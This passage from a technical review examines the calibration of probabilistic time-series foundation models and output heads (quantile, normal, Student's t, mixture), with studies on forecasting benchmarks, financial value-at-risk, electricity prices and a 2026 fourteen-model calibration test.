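| Dataset | PCE, foundation models | PCE, N-BEATS | PCE, ARIMA | CCE, foundation models | CCE, N-BEATS | CCE, ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.012 to 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 | −0.02 to 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.35 |
| Shop sales | 0.031 to 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 | −0.03 to 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.26 |
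| Glucose | 0.031 to 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 | −0.05 to 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Heart rate | 0.048 to 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 | −0.06 to 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.41 |
| Crime | 0.014 to 0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 | −0.04 to 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.34 |
| Patents | 0.154 to 0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

On every dataset except patents, all five foundation models were better calibrated than both baselines, and they showed no common tendency towards over- or underconfidence. The baselines were underconfident on the same five datasets. A further test on part of the GIFT-Eval benchmark gave similar results.

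However, ARIMA's intervals look suspect. As a control, Adler and colleagues tested all the models on independent draws from a standard normal distribution, where ARIMA should be nearly perfect. Its point forecasts were the most accurate, but its intervals were 2.03 times as wide as they should have been. ARIMA had more than a thousand past values to estimate the noise level from, and the normal distribution is the correct shape for these data, so the factor of two probably comes from how the study computed ARIMA's quantiles. Halving ARIMA's intervals would give an SIW of 0.98 on the glucose data, within the foundation models' range of 0.76 to 1.00. On the review counts it would give 0.57, still more than twice the foundation models' 0.18 to 0.25.

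N-BEATS was also a weak baseline, since its point error on pure noise was 32% higher than ARIMA's. The foundation models' low PCE values are therefore better evidence of their calibration than their lead over the baselines is.

The glucose results show that well-calibrated forecasts can still be vague. Most of the foundation models' intervals were nearly as wide as the spread of the readings, and the point forecasts were poor.

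Patents were the exception for all the models, and YingLong did worse than both baselines. Adler and colleagues describe every model as overconfident on these data, but overconfidence explains little of the error for some models. Chronos-Bolt's CCE of 0.028 would account for a PCE of about 0.012, but its PCE was 0.176. The rest must come from errors that cancel in the CCE. For example, if patent counts grow faster than forecast, too many outcomes lie above all the predicted quantiles. The 64-month horizon is long enough for a trend to change.

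These figures are averages, and they cover only zero-shot forecasts of single series. The forecast windows also overlap, so the number of forecasts overstates the independent evidence. The 4,110 crime forecasts, for instance, come from only five boroughs. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* later objected that pooling all horizons can hide errors that cancel out. *Improving Conditional Coverage in Time-Series Foundation Models via Direct Volatility Modeling* similarly reports that intervals from several foundation models cover too few outcomes in volatile periods even when their average coverage is nearly right.

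### When the quantile loss picks the wrong model

Earlier claims that foundation models are well calibrated relied mostly on the CRPS or the weighted quantile loss, neither of which measures calibration alone. On the glucose data, ARIMA had the lowest weighted quantile loss, at 56.3, just ahead of TiRex at 56.6, but it was less well calibrated, with a PCE of 0.141 compared with 0.031 for TiRex.

The crime data are a second example. N-BEATS had the lowest loss, at 37.8, compared with 39.3 for the best foundation model. But its PCE was 0.103, about three times that of the worst-calibrated foundation model. If ARIMA and N-BEATS had used different kinds of output heads, a benchmark based on this loss alone could have made the wrong head look better calibrated.

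### Exchanging the heads

Adler and colleagues ran each pretrained backbone on a training set, stored the features it produced, and trained four new heads on them: a normal head, a Student's t head, a mixture head and, as a control, a quantile head. The mixture followed the design of Moirai 1.0, with normal, Student's t and log-normal components. Its fourth component was a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at the centre, because training with Moirai's negative binomial component had convergence problems.

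The training set, TSMixup, consists of artificial series. *Chronos* makes each one by drawing a few real series at random, bringing them to a common scale and averaging them with random weights. Liu and colleagues included blended series of this kind in the pretraining data for Moirai 2.0, so its backbone had already been trained on similar series. Averaging can make extreme values less extreme. If one of two independent series with equal weights and equal variation jumps by ten standard deviations, the average jumps by only about seven of its own standard deviations.

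The retrained quantile heads forecast as well as the original ones, so the new training set had not made the forecasts worse. Adler and colleagues then tested every combination of backbone and head on the six datasets. They published the results for the heads only as plots, which show three main findings:

- The quantile, Student's t and mixture heads had very similar PCE values on all datasets, with no significant advantage for any of them.
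- The normal heads always had a lower CCE than the others, which means wider intervals relative to the outcomes, and in most cases a higher PCE.
- Point accuracy was similar for all heads, though occasionally slightly worse for the normal one.

Two more mixtures, one of five normal distributions and one of five Student's t distributions, were about as well calibrated as the three better heads.

This is the most direct evidence on one reason Khwaja and colleagues gave for Toto's new head, that quantile heads had become standard "for their stability and calibration". Quantile heads showed no calibration advantage over Student's t or mixture heads at the deciles in the exchange. The exchange did not test stability in the same way, because the backbones were fixed. In ordinary training, a huge gradient from a density head also changes the backbone's weights, but here it could disturb only the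 last layer. The trouble with the negative binomial component suggests that even training only the last layer can fail for some distributions.

Another limitation is that all five fixed backbones had learned their features with quantile heads, so the study doesn't show how well a backbone would do if trained with a Student's t head from the start. The difference could be large. Switching from a mixture to quantiles reduced the point error by 12.5% in Moirai 2.0's ablation, whereas exchanging only the last layer of the fixed backbones made little difference to accuracy. Much of Moirai's gain may therefore have come from the effect of the new loss on the backbone.

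Two results from Adler and colleagues weaken their suggestion that foundation models avoid overconfidence because they train on the quantile loss, which takes calibration into account. N-BEATS also trained on the quantile loss, after a search in which that loss beat a normal likelihood on every dataset, but it was still poorly calibrated. Student's t and mixture heads, which normally train on the negative log-likelihood (NLL), were as well calibrated as the quantile heads.

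### A normal curve fitted to heavy tails

Adler and colleagues only speculate about why the normal heads did worse, suggesting that the distribution is not expressive enough. The earlier example of a normal head trained on Student's t outcomes with three degrees of freedom, which is not from their study, illustrates how this could make a head underconfident. With a scale of 1, the head learns a standard deviation of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. An interval that extends $z$ of these standard deviations either side of the centre covers a share

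$$C(z)=\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arctan z+\frac{z}{1+z^2}\right)$$

of the outcomes. The table gives the results for the four intervals in the CCE and for two wider ones.

| Stated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 20% | 31% |
| 40% | 57% |
| 60% | 76% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 95% | 95.7% |
| 99.9% | 98.9% |

The head changes from underconfident to overconfident between 96% and 97% stated coverage. At 99.9%, the overconfidence is serious, with about 1.1% of outcomes falling outside the interval instead of 0.1%.

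Rare outcomes cause this by increasing the variance. Only about one outcome in 36 lies more than four scales from the centre, but these outcomes contribute about half the variance. They widen the normal curve on all days, including the great majority when nothing unusual happens.

A test on deciles checks intervals no wider than 80%, so it detects only the underconfidence. In this example it would give a CCE of −0.13 and a PCE of 0.06. Adler and colleagues ran a separate tail test, but it used only the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, where the normal head in the example is still underconfident. They recommend that future tests use levels such as 0.001 and 0.999.

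The good calibration of the five-normal mixture fits this explanation. A mixture can combine a narrow normal for ordinary days with a wide one for extremes, so the forecast as a whole need not be normal. But the outcomes within each period need not have heavy tails. If a backbone cannot distinguish calm periods from volatile ones, its head has to describe both with one distribution, and normal outcomes from the two kinds of period have heavy tails when combined.

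### Coverage outside the deciles

The head exchange evaluates only the deciles, so it cannot show whether a Student's t head describes the tails better than a quantile head. *t0* tests quantiles further into the tails on 12 forecasting tasks from GIFT-Eval, but it compares complete models with different backbones. Toto here means version 1.0, and t0-alpha is the first model that *t0* describes.

| Model | Levels predicted | Outcomes below the 0.01 quantile | Outcomes below the 0.99 quantile | Coverage of 80% interval |
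|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toto | All, by sampling | 1.3% | 97.6% | 78.3% |
| Chronos-2 | 21, from 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.9% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| TiRex | 9, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 9.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% |
| t0-alpha | 5, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 9.1% | 88.9% | 79.8% |

When a user requests the 0.99 quantile from TiRex or t0-alpha, the software returns the 0.9 quantile, which the true outcome exceeds about one time in nine instead of one in a hundred. Toto's mixture head and Chronos-2's finer quantile grid both come much closer to one in a hundred, so accurate tail quantiles do not require a density head. But Chronos-2 had the least accurate 80% interval of the four models, and sampling from Toto took about two hours for these tasks.

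t0-alpha's developers also tried adding tails to its forecasts after training. They assumed that the probability of exceeding a value falls exponentially beyond the 0.9 quantile, and used the 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles to set the rate. They modeled the left tail the same way. On the 12 tasks, 97.6% of outcomes then fell below the 0.99 quantile, the same share as for Toto.

This correction again assumes a shape for the distribution. The earlier normal and Student's t forecasts of strawberry demand have the same 0.9 quantile, 125.6 kilograms. Extending them with exponential tails gives a 0.99 quantile of 156 kilograms for the normal forecast and 160 for the Student's t, while the true values are 147 and 171. The errors are larger at the 0.999 quantile, where the extended normal forecast gives 187 kilograms instead of 162 and the extended Student's t gives 194 instead of 260.

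### Overconfidence in long autoregressive forecasts

In another experiment, Adler and colleagues extended the forecasts to 256 steps. Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 forecast a block of steps in one pass, add the result to their input and forecast the next block. The study varied the block length and compared two ways of carrying uncertainty from one block to the next. Branching, the multi-quantile decoding used by Moirai 2.0, continues the forecast separately from each predicted quantile. The trajectory method draws 100 random paths, and Toto 1.0 uses the same approach with more paths. The heart-rate and patent series were too short for this test, which left four datasets.

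All the autoregressive forecasts were overconfident, and shorter blocks made this worse. With branching and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the CCE was often above 0.15. A normal forecast with the right location has a CCE of about 0.15 when its scale is two thirds of the true one. The trajectory method was generally better calibrated than branching at the same block length. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast all 256 steps without using their own forecasts as inputs, tended to be better calibrated still, with no clear over- or underconfidence.

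The weakness of branching is consistent with the strawberry example, in which multi-quantile decoding lost part of the spread in each round. Sampling reduces this loss, but the sampled values within a block do not move together as real ones do. According to Adler and colleagues, this happens because the head predicts a separate distribution for each step and the sampling draws from these distributions independently.

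Suppose again that each day's demand equals the previous day's plus a random change with a standard deviation of 10 kilograms. The average demand over the next 16 days has a standard deviation of 24 kilograms. If a model predicts the right distribution for each of the 16 days but samples the days independently, the averages of its paths have a standard deviation of only 7 kilograms. If the forecast for the next block depends on the recent average, it starts with much too little uncertainty. DeepAR avoids this problem by sampling one step at a time.

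Longer blocks worsen this loss of dependence, but they also feed forecast errors into later forecasts fewer times. Longer blocks gave better calibration, so the accumulation of errors seems to have mattered more in these tests.

The study sampled paths from quantile heads by interpolating linearly between the predicted quantiles. This method does not specify how to draw the lowest and highest 10% of values. If each of those draws is set to the nearest decile, draws from a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 10 have a standard deviation of only 8.2. A Student's t head would supply these values directly, so it might reduce the overconfidence further, but the study did not repeat the long forecasts with the swapped heads.

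*t0* also compares the methods on even longer forecasts, using CRPS instead of calibration. The test used 138 series and a horizon of 3,072 steps, which t0-alpha normally forecasts in three blocks. Carrying five quantile paths forward gave a CRPS 4.8% lower on average than carrying only the median. Forecasting all 3,072 steps in a single pass was almost as accurate as using the quantile paths and took one fourteenth of the time. Replacing the model's forecasts with real observations after each block helped far more than any of these choices, giving a CRPS about a quarter lower than with the quantile paths.

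## Density heads on financial returns

The experiment that swapped heads on foundation models tested only the deciles, but banks need quantiles much further into the tails. Returns, the relative changes in a price from one period to the next, have heavy tails and are almost impossible to predict. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) compared several foundation models with a forecast of zero return on five US stocks. Only Chronos on Amazon and Moirai 2.0 on Google were significantly more accurate than the zero forecast. When no model can improve much on a location near zero, heads differ mainly in the width and shape of the distributions they predict.

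### Value-at-risk under a normal curve

The 1% value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed in only 1% of periods. It is the negative of the return's 0.01 quantile. To test a model, a bank counts the breaches, which are periods when the loss exceeded the VaR. Expected shortfall is the average loss in periods when the loss exceeds the VaR.

A normal head misstates the risk by an amount that depends on the level. The table gives the calculated share of breaches when returns follow a Student's t distribution and the head has learned the correct mean and standard deviation.

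| VaR level | 3 degrees of freedom | 5 degrees of freedom | 10 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.64% | 0.52% | 0.31% |

The normal head has slightly fewer breaches than it should at the 5% level, but three to six times as many as it should at the 0.1% level.

### Three heads on monthly returns since 1871

In *Heads, Not Backbones*, He and Zhang (2026) trained four backbones with three heads each on monthly S&P 500 returns from 1871 to 2023. They used five test periods of 128 months, four horizons from one to 12 months and three random seeds, for a total of 720 training runs.

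The point head was trained with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. To score it as a distribution, He and Zhang centered a normal curve on each forecast, with the standard deviation of the training errors. The comparison is therefore among a normal distribution of constant width, one with a predicted width, and a mixture of four normals. The table gives the improvement in CRPS over the TimesNet backbone with a point head.

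| Backbone | Point, 1 month | Normal, 1 month | Mixture, 1 month | Normal, 12 months | Mixture, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 0.00% | 2.87% | 5.44% | −0.23% | 3.37% |
| DLinear | −0.58% | 1.76% | 3.55% | −0.75% | 1.97% |
| N-BEATS | −0.32% | 4.17% | 6.42% | 2.84% | 4.07% |
| iTransformer | −0.43% | −0.90% | 2.57% | −0.35% | 3.39% |

On average across all backbones and horizons, the normal head improved the CRPS by about 1.3%, and the mixture improved it by a further 2.4%. The mixture was significantly better than the point head in all 16 combinations of backbone and horizon. The normal head was significantly better in only six, and significantly worse in two with iTransformer.

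The 90% intervals covered 96% of outcomes with point heads, 88% to 96% with normal heads and 88% to 93% with mixtures. Wide intervals are expected from the point heads because their constant width comes from training data that always include the 1930s. Squared error did not distinguish the heads, and a statistical test could not rule out any of the 12 models as the most accurate.

The paper's title is stronger than these results support. Changing the backbone makes little difference with a point head, but the mixture models range from 2.6% to 6.4% at one month ahead. That spread is about as large as the average gain from replacing a point head with a mixture.

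### How far the monthly results hold

The significance tests use five pairs of numbers, one for each test period. The best result is a 6.4% gain for N-BEATS with a mixture, but its 95% bootstrap interval runs from −2.3% to 3.9%, which includes zero and excludes 6.4%. He and Zhang explain that 6.4% is an average of percentages, while the bootstrap compares average CRPS values. The bootstrap's comparison gives more weight to volatile periods, so the gain was probably smaller in those periods.

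Some of He and Zhang's results fit poorly with their conclusion that mixtures help most in crises. With TimesNet, the mixture head was 13.9% better than the normal head in the 1970s at a 12-month horizon, but 5.3% worse in the 2008 financial crisis at a one-month horizon. He and Zhang left out a fifth backbone, PatchTST, because density heads failed on it. On daily S&P 500 returns, PatchTST's point head worked normally, but its one-day CRPS was 141% worse than the baseline's when it used a normal head and 65% worse when it used a mixture head.

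They repeated the experiment on four daily series, including the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility. The table gives average improvements in CRPS.

| Series | Point | Normal | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 returns, monthly | −0.09% | 1.18% | 3.59% |
| S&P 500 returns, daily | 0.02% | 0.48% | 0.97% |
| VIX level, daily | −0.08% | −24.40% | 3.84% |
| 10-year Treasury yield, daily | −2.05% | −4.72% | −0.62% |
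| EUR/USD returns, daily | 0.00% | −6.96% | −0.06% |

According to the paper's text, the order reverses on Treasury yields and EUR/USD, with the mixture behind the point head at every horizon. In the averages, however, the mixture is ahead on Treasury yields and practically level on EUR/USD. The normal head failed much more clearly, doing worse than a constant width on three of the five series.

The normal heads' poor location estimates explain the VIX result better than He and Zhang's account does. Their squared error was 3.9 times that of a random-walk forecast, compared with 1.02 times for the point heads. Likelihood training also harmed the location in the sine-curve experiment. He and Zhang attribute the VIX result to spikes that a single normal distribution cannot represent, but the point head's distribution is also a single normal.

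The paper also concludes that the backbone matters more than the head at horizons of six months or longer. It bases this on two classical models, ARIMA and GARCH, which beat the neural baseline at one and three months but were 37% to 51% worse at six and 12 months. He and Zhang attribute the gap at longer horizons to classical forecasts decaying to the long-run mean and variance. But a point head with a constant width gives nearly the same forecast, so the decay cannot explain so large a gap. Among the four neural backbones, the spread between the mixture models shrinks from 3.9 percentage points at one month to 2.1 at 12 months.

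The mixture head's pinball loss was 8.9% lower than the point head's at the 5% level but 7.2% higher at the 1% level. He and Zhang attribute the higher loss at 1% to the thin tails of the mixture's normal components, but the point head's single normal also has thin tails. Scarce data probably contributed, because ten years of monthly returns contain only one or two months from the worst 1%.

Their backtest has the same limitation. N-BEATS with a mixture passed Kupiec's test in all five periods. The test checks whether the number of breaches is compatible with the stated level, but at the 1% level, 128 months of data can pass with zero to four breaches, a rate of up to 3.1%. Results also varied by backbone. With TimesNet, the mixture raised the estimated expected shortfall from 9.75% to 14.02% of the portfolio's value, which would require 44% more capital.

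The constant-width normal of the TimesNet point head had breach rates of 2.7% at the 5% level and 1.4% at the 1% level, close to the 3.3% and 1.4% calculated for a Student's t with three degrees of freedom. This suggests that a Student's t head could help, but neither the main experiment nor the appendices test one. They use a skewed Student's t only in GARCH-type models. At the one-month horizon, using it changed the CRPS result of a standard GARCH model from −0.75% to 0.34%.

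### Normal and Student's t heads on daily returns

Michańków (2025) directly compared normal, Student's t and skewed Student's t outputs in *Forecasting Probability Distributions of Financial Returns with Deep Neural Networks*. He trained a recurrent and a convolutional network to forecast the next day's return with each distribution. The data were six stock indices from 2000 to 2021, with 2,487 forecasts for each. The table gives the breach rates of the recurrent network.

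| Index | 5% VaR, normal | 5% VaR, Student's t | 1% VaR, normal | 1% VaR, Student's t | 1% VaR, skewed t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (US) | 4.86% | 5.34% | 1.97% | 1.01% | 0.84% |
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | 4.46% | 4.58% | 1.88% | 1.01% | 0.64% |
| DAX (Germany) | 5.87% | 6.59% | 1.97% | 1.16% | 0.88% |
| WIG (Poland) | 4.82% | 4.95% | 1.84% | 1.20% | 0.76% |
| KOSPI (South Korea) | 5.42% | 4.46% | 1.93% | 0.84% | 0.44% |
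| Bovespa (Brazil) | 5.18% | 3.65% | 1.24% | 0.68% | 0.32% |

At the 5% level, the normal head was as good as Student's t. At 1%, it had nearly twice as many breaches as it should on five of the six indices. On the S&P 500, where 25 breaches were expected, the normal head had 49 and the Student's t head had 25. If breaches are independent, the standard error of these rates is about 0.2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the normal head's excess breaches. Results for the convolutional network were similar, with breach rates at the 1% level averaging 1.8% for the normal head and 0.9% for Student's t.

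The normal head's good result at the 5% level may come from two errors that cancel, the wrong distribution shape and a scale that is too small. If returns follow a Student's t with five degrees of freedom and the head's scale is 5% too small, the calculated breach rates are 5.0% at the 5% level and 1.8% at the 1% level, close to the averages in Michańków's experiment.

The CRPS was nearly the same for both heads. On the S&P 500, the recurrent network had a CRPS of 0.515 with a normal head and 0.514 with Student's t, although Student's t halved the 1% breach rate. With the convolutional network, the CRPS was even slightly higher for Student's t. The NLL differed more between the heads. For the recurrent network, it was 1.26 with the normal head and 1.21 with Student's t.

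With the recurrent network, the skewed Student's t version had the lowest CRPS and NLL on the three indices for which Michańków lists those scores. However, its 1% VaR was breached only 0.65% of the time on average, so a bank that used it would hold more capital than necessary. A test of calibration across the whole distribution also rejected both Student's t versions of the recurrent network on the S&P 500, despite their better tails.

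A normal distribution can work at the 1% level when the model follows changes in volatility closely. Michańków also fitted GARCH models, and the best ones for the Nikkei, the DAX and the KOSPI had normal errors, with breach rates between 0.80% and 0.92%. He picked them from 12 variants after seeing the results, which favours them. Still, a model that distinguishes calm periods from volatile ones leaves lighter tails for the head to describe, and Michańków's networks had only the last ten days of data for making that distinction.

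Mixtures of Student's t distributions also work on daily returns. *DELPHYNE* (Ding, Mittal and Gopal, 2025) describes a foundation model trained on general and financial data, whereas Lag-Llama had no financial data in its pretraining. On the same backbone, a Student's t mixture had about the same NLL on stock returns as Moirai's four-part mixture, and both did better than a single distribution. After fine-tuning, the foundation model had an NLL of 1.741 for the next-day returns of 14 large US stocks, and a much simpler model, GARCH with Student's t errors, did almost as well at about 1.75.

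### Aggregated returns and milder data

Adding up returns over time brings them closer to a normal distribution. Excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight, is 0 for the normal and 6 for a Student's t with five degrees of freedom. For a sum of $n$ independent returns it falls to

$$\kappa_n=\frac{\kappa_1}{n}$$

A month of 21 trading days would then have an excess kurtosis of only 0.3, and a normal head's breach rate at the 1% level would be slightly above 1%. Real returns approach a normal distribution more slowly because volatile days come in clusters. He and Zhang's monthly returns have an excess kurtosis of about 3, so monthly data are closer to normal than daily data but still not normal.

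A heavy-tailed distribution can worsen forecasts over several days. *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025) examined classical models of ten-day expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, calibrated to a period of market stress. Replacing the normal distribution with a skewed Student's t increased nearly all forecast errors, by 9% to 67%. The GARCH models were among the worst affected. The scale is already large in a stressed period, and heavier tails can push the estimated loss too high.

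On milder data, a Student's t may help for reasons unrelated to tails. In *Rethinking Likelihood distributions*, Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026) trained Bayesian networks with either a normal loss or a Student's t loss with five degrees of freedom. The weights in these networks are random, and the forecast width comes from repeated runs with different weights. On German electricity demand, the Student's t loss gave a significantly lower CRPS for eight of nine network sizes, but the calibration plots looked the same.

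In simulations with normal noise and only 300 examples, the normal loss had the lowest CRPS for three of four networks. With 3,000 or more examples, the Student's t loss was at least as good. Because the noise was still normal, with no heavy tails to describe, the benefit must come from how the loss affects training.

### Coverage and width in t-distributed networks

Pourkamali-Anaraki measured coverage and interval width directly, on tabular data rather than time series. Each network had one hidden layer and either a normal head, a Student's t head with learned degrees of freedom, or a single quantile output. The quantile method needed two separate networks, one for the 0.05 quantile and one for the 0.95 quantile.

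One test used simulated data in which a tenth of the training points had extra noise. In a typical run, the 90% intervals from both density heads covered 95% of outcomes, but the Student's t head's intervals were 19% narrower than the Normal head's. The quantile networks' intervals were the narrowest and covered 90% of outcomes.

The largest real dataset contained 10,000 students with exam-performance scores between 10 and 100. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

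| Hidden units | Coverage, normal | Width, normal | Coverage, Student's t | Width, Student's t | Coverage, quantiles | Width, quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87.5% | 194.7 | 90.8% | 6.8 | 89.8% | 10.1 |
| 32 | 94.0% | 186.6 | 90.7% | 6.8 | 90.3% | 7.5 |
| 128 | 96.0% | 150.3 | 90.1% | 6.7 | 89.6% | 6.8 |

The normal head's intervals are wider than the whole range of scores and more than 20 times as wide as the Student's t head's. Heavy tails in the data cannot explain this. Even if the data followed a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a well-trained normal head's 90% intervals would be only about 21% too wide. The normal networks evidently failed to train properly under the shared settings, so the experiment is good evidence that the Student's t head is easier to train without tuning, but weak evidence about the value of heavier tails.

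A Student's t head does not guarantee coverage either. On a dataset of 768 buildings, its median coverage was 88% to 90%, with intervals 6 to 8 units wide. The normal head had higher coverage, but its median interval width was between 16 and 49 units, and the data span only 37 units.

### Spikes in electricity prices

Electricity prices have heavy tails too, but their spikes also make them skewed, and a symmetric Student's t cannot represent skew. Forecasters therefore often use Johnson's SU, a four-parameter distribution with adjustable skewness and tail weight. In *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (2026), Johnson's SU gave better forecasts in both tails than a normal distribution when all four of its parameters could vary with the inputs.

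Flexible tails do not ensure good coverage when the market changes. *NBMLSS* (2024) reports that neural networks with Johnson's SU heads were still partly overconfident in several tests and adapted poorly to large price shifts. Such networks are still strong competitors. Lipiecki and Weron used one as a benchmark for foundation models in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025. Only the TabPFN models, which are designed for tabular data, were consistently more accurate, and battery trading still earned more with the benchmark's forecasts when the trader's risk tolerance was low.

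## The calibration of fourteen foundation models in 2026

Tests on share prices or electricity prices cover a few markets at a time. Thomas Decker and Volker Tresp published a much broader test in November 2026, in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*. They measured the calibration of 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from the GIFT-Eval benchmark, which counts hourly and daily versions of the same traffic data as two configurations. They used the models zero-shot, meaning without fine-tuning on these datasets, but some models may have seen similar series, or parts of the same ones, in pretraining.

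### Four kinds of output

Decker and Tresp sort foundation models by the form in which they express uncertainty.

| Kind of output | What the model gives for a future value | Models in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric density | Parameters of a distribution | Moirai 1.1 (three sizes), Moirai-MoE (two sizes) |
| Discretized distribution | A probability for each of many fixed value ranges | Chronos-T5 (two sizes), TabPFN-TS |
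| Quantiles | Values at chosen levels | Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt (two sizes), TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 |
| Generated samples | Random draws, without a density or quantiles | Sundial |

Chronos-T5 is the original Chronos, which divides values into 4,096 ranges. Sundial uses flow matching, a method that learns to turn random noise into a plausible future. To compare these different outputs, Decker and Tresp reduced every forecast to the nine deciles from 0.1 to 0.9. For Moirai, Chronos-T5 and Sundial, they estimated the deciles from 100 sample paths. Using 500 paths instead changed the errors by at most 0.002.

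The parametric group contains only Moirai models, all of which use the mixture of four distributions. The test did not include Lag-Llama or Toto 1.0, so it provides no direct evidence on a single Student's t head or on a mixture of Student's t distributions.

### Errors that cancel across horizons and forecasts

The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) depends on which forecasts are used to compute the share of outcomes below each quantile. Suppose a model predicts the 0.9 quantile of strawberry demand for each of the next two days. The table shows how often demand stayed below the predicted quantile, separately for the half of the forecasts with the lowest predicted values and the half with the highest.

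| Days ahead | Low forecasts | High forecasts | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| 2 | 74% | 94% | 84% |

Over the two days combined, demand stayed below the predicted 90% quantile 90% of the time, so the pooled error is zero. But the quantile is too high for the first day and too low for the second, and the error per horizon is 0.06. Within each day, the error also depends on the predicted value. Splitting each day into low and high forecasts gives four cells with errors of 3, 9, 16 and 4 percentage points, for an average error of 0.08.

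In general, let $p_h(\tau)$ be the share of outcomes below the predicted $\tau$ quantile at horizon $h$, and let $c_h(\tau,\hat q)$ be the same share among forecasts that predicted the value $\hat q$. With averages over the nine levels and all $H$ horizons, the three errors are

$$E_{\text{pooled}}=\frac19\sum_\tau\Big|\frac1H\sum_h \big(p_h(\tau)-\tau\big)\Big|,\qquad E_{\text{horizon}}=\frac1{9H}\sum_{\tau,h}\big|p_h(\tau)-\tau\big|,$$

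$$E_{\text{value}}=\frac1{9H}\sum_{\tau,h}\mathbb{E}\,\big|c_h(\tau,\hat q)-\tau\big|$$

The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so the pooled error is never larger than the error per horizon, which is never larger than the error given the predicted value.

The error given the predicted value is the hardest to estimate, because few forecasts predict exactly the same value. Decker and Tresp used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases, to relate coverage to the predicted value. Such a curve also fits chance patterns. They measured this effect by randomly exchanging the records of hits and misses between series, which removes any real link between coverage and the predicted value. On the configurations where this was possible, chance explained about half of the average difference between the error given the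 predicted value and the error per horizon. Isotonic regression can also miss cases in which coverage falls as the predicted value rises.

Chance affects the error per horizon too. With 50 independent forecasts at each horizon, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average error of about 0.05, and with 1,000 forecasts about 0.01. Thirteen of the 55 configurations have fewer than 50 forecast windows.

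### Results by kind of output

The next table gives the range of average errors within each group of models. "Worst horizon" is the error at the horizon with the poorest calibration.

| Models | Pooled | Per horizon | Worst horizon | Given predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.1 and Moirai-MoE | 0.048 to 0.054 | 0.078 to 0.086 | 0.154 to 0.161 | 0.120 to 0.128 |
| Quantile models | 0.050 to 0.074 | 0.080 to 0.101 | 0.149 to 0.171 | 0.116 to 0.125 |
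| TabPFN-TS | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.154 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-T5 | 0.102 to 0.104 | 0.124 to 0.125 | 0.194 to 0.196 | 0.149 to 0.152 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.241 | 0.196 |

Errors measured separately at each horizon were on average 40% larger than errors pooled across horizons. Chance accounts for part of this difference, but it was statistically significant for 82% of the model and dataset pairs that Decker and Tresp could test, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone. Errors increased further when also conditioned on the predicted value, and this increase was significant for 65% of pairs.

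Sundial's forecasts were severely overconfident. Its 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. A normal forecast with the correct mean would have the same coverage if its standard deviation were about 41% of the correct value.

The Moirai mixtures were at least as well calibrated as the quantile models. This agrees with the experiment in which Adler and colleagues swapped output heads and found no advantage for quantile heads over mixtures or Student's t. The standard errors of the pooled errors are mostly between 0.005 and 0.011, so the ranking of the best models means little. The 14 models also differ in backbone and training data, so their output heads may not explain the differences in calibration. Chronos-Bolt had about half the pooled error of Chronos-T5, but it replaced both the output layer and the step-by-step sampling of the older model, and either change could be responsible.

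Decker and Tresp extended the test to quantiles from 0.01 to 0.99 for one model of each kind. At the extremes, the medium-sized Moirai 1.1 and Chronos-2 had nearly the same error per horizon, about 0.01, although Moirai computes these quantiles from its density and Chronos-2 learned them directly. An average error of 0.01 is still large for an event with a stated probability of 1 in 100, because the event might happen twice as often. Chronos-T5 and Sundial did far worse, with roughly 14% and 16% of outcomes below the predicted 0.01 quantile.

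### Pollution peaks and rush-hour traffic

The smallest Moirai looked well calibrated on hourly air-pollution data, with a pooled error of 0.015 and a per-horizon error of 0.032. Decker and Tresp divided its forecasts into five groups by predicted value. In the highest group, where the model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below the predicted 0.1 quantile, compared with about 2% in the lowest group. A city that restricts traffic when the predicted 0.1 quantile exceeds a legal limit would expect at most one restriction in ten to be unnecessary. If the limit were in the range of the peak forecasts, about one restriction in four could be unnecessary.

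Forecasts of Seattle traffic speeds, measured every five minutes, had the opposite error at the low end of the range. When the smaller Chronos-T5 predicted congestion, 29% of the actual speeds were above its 0.9 quantile. In both cases the forecasts were too extreme, because pollution peaks were lower than predicted and traffic jams were milder. Decker and Tresp found the same pattern, with smaller errors, in several other models and datasets, including TiRex on weekly electricity use.

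Cancellation across horizons can be just as large. On hourly Seattle speeds, the smallest Moirai model had a pooled error of 0.008 but a per-horizon error of 0.098. Each forecast covers exactly 48 hours, so a given horizon always falls at the same time of day. Coverage was too high at some hours and too low at others, by up to 38 percentage points. A driver planning a trip at 8 a.m. tomorrow gets the full error for that hour.

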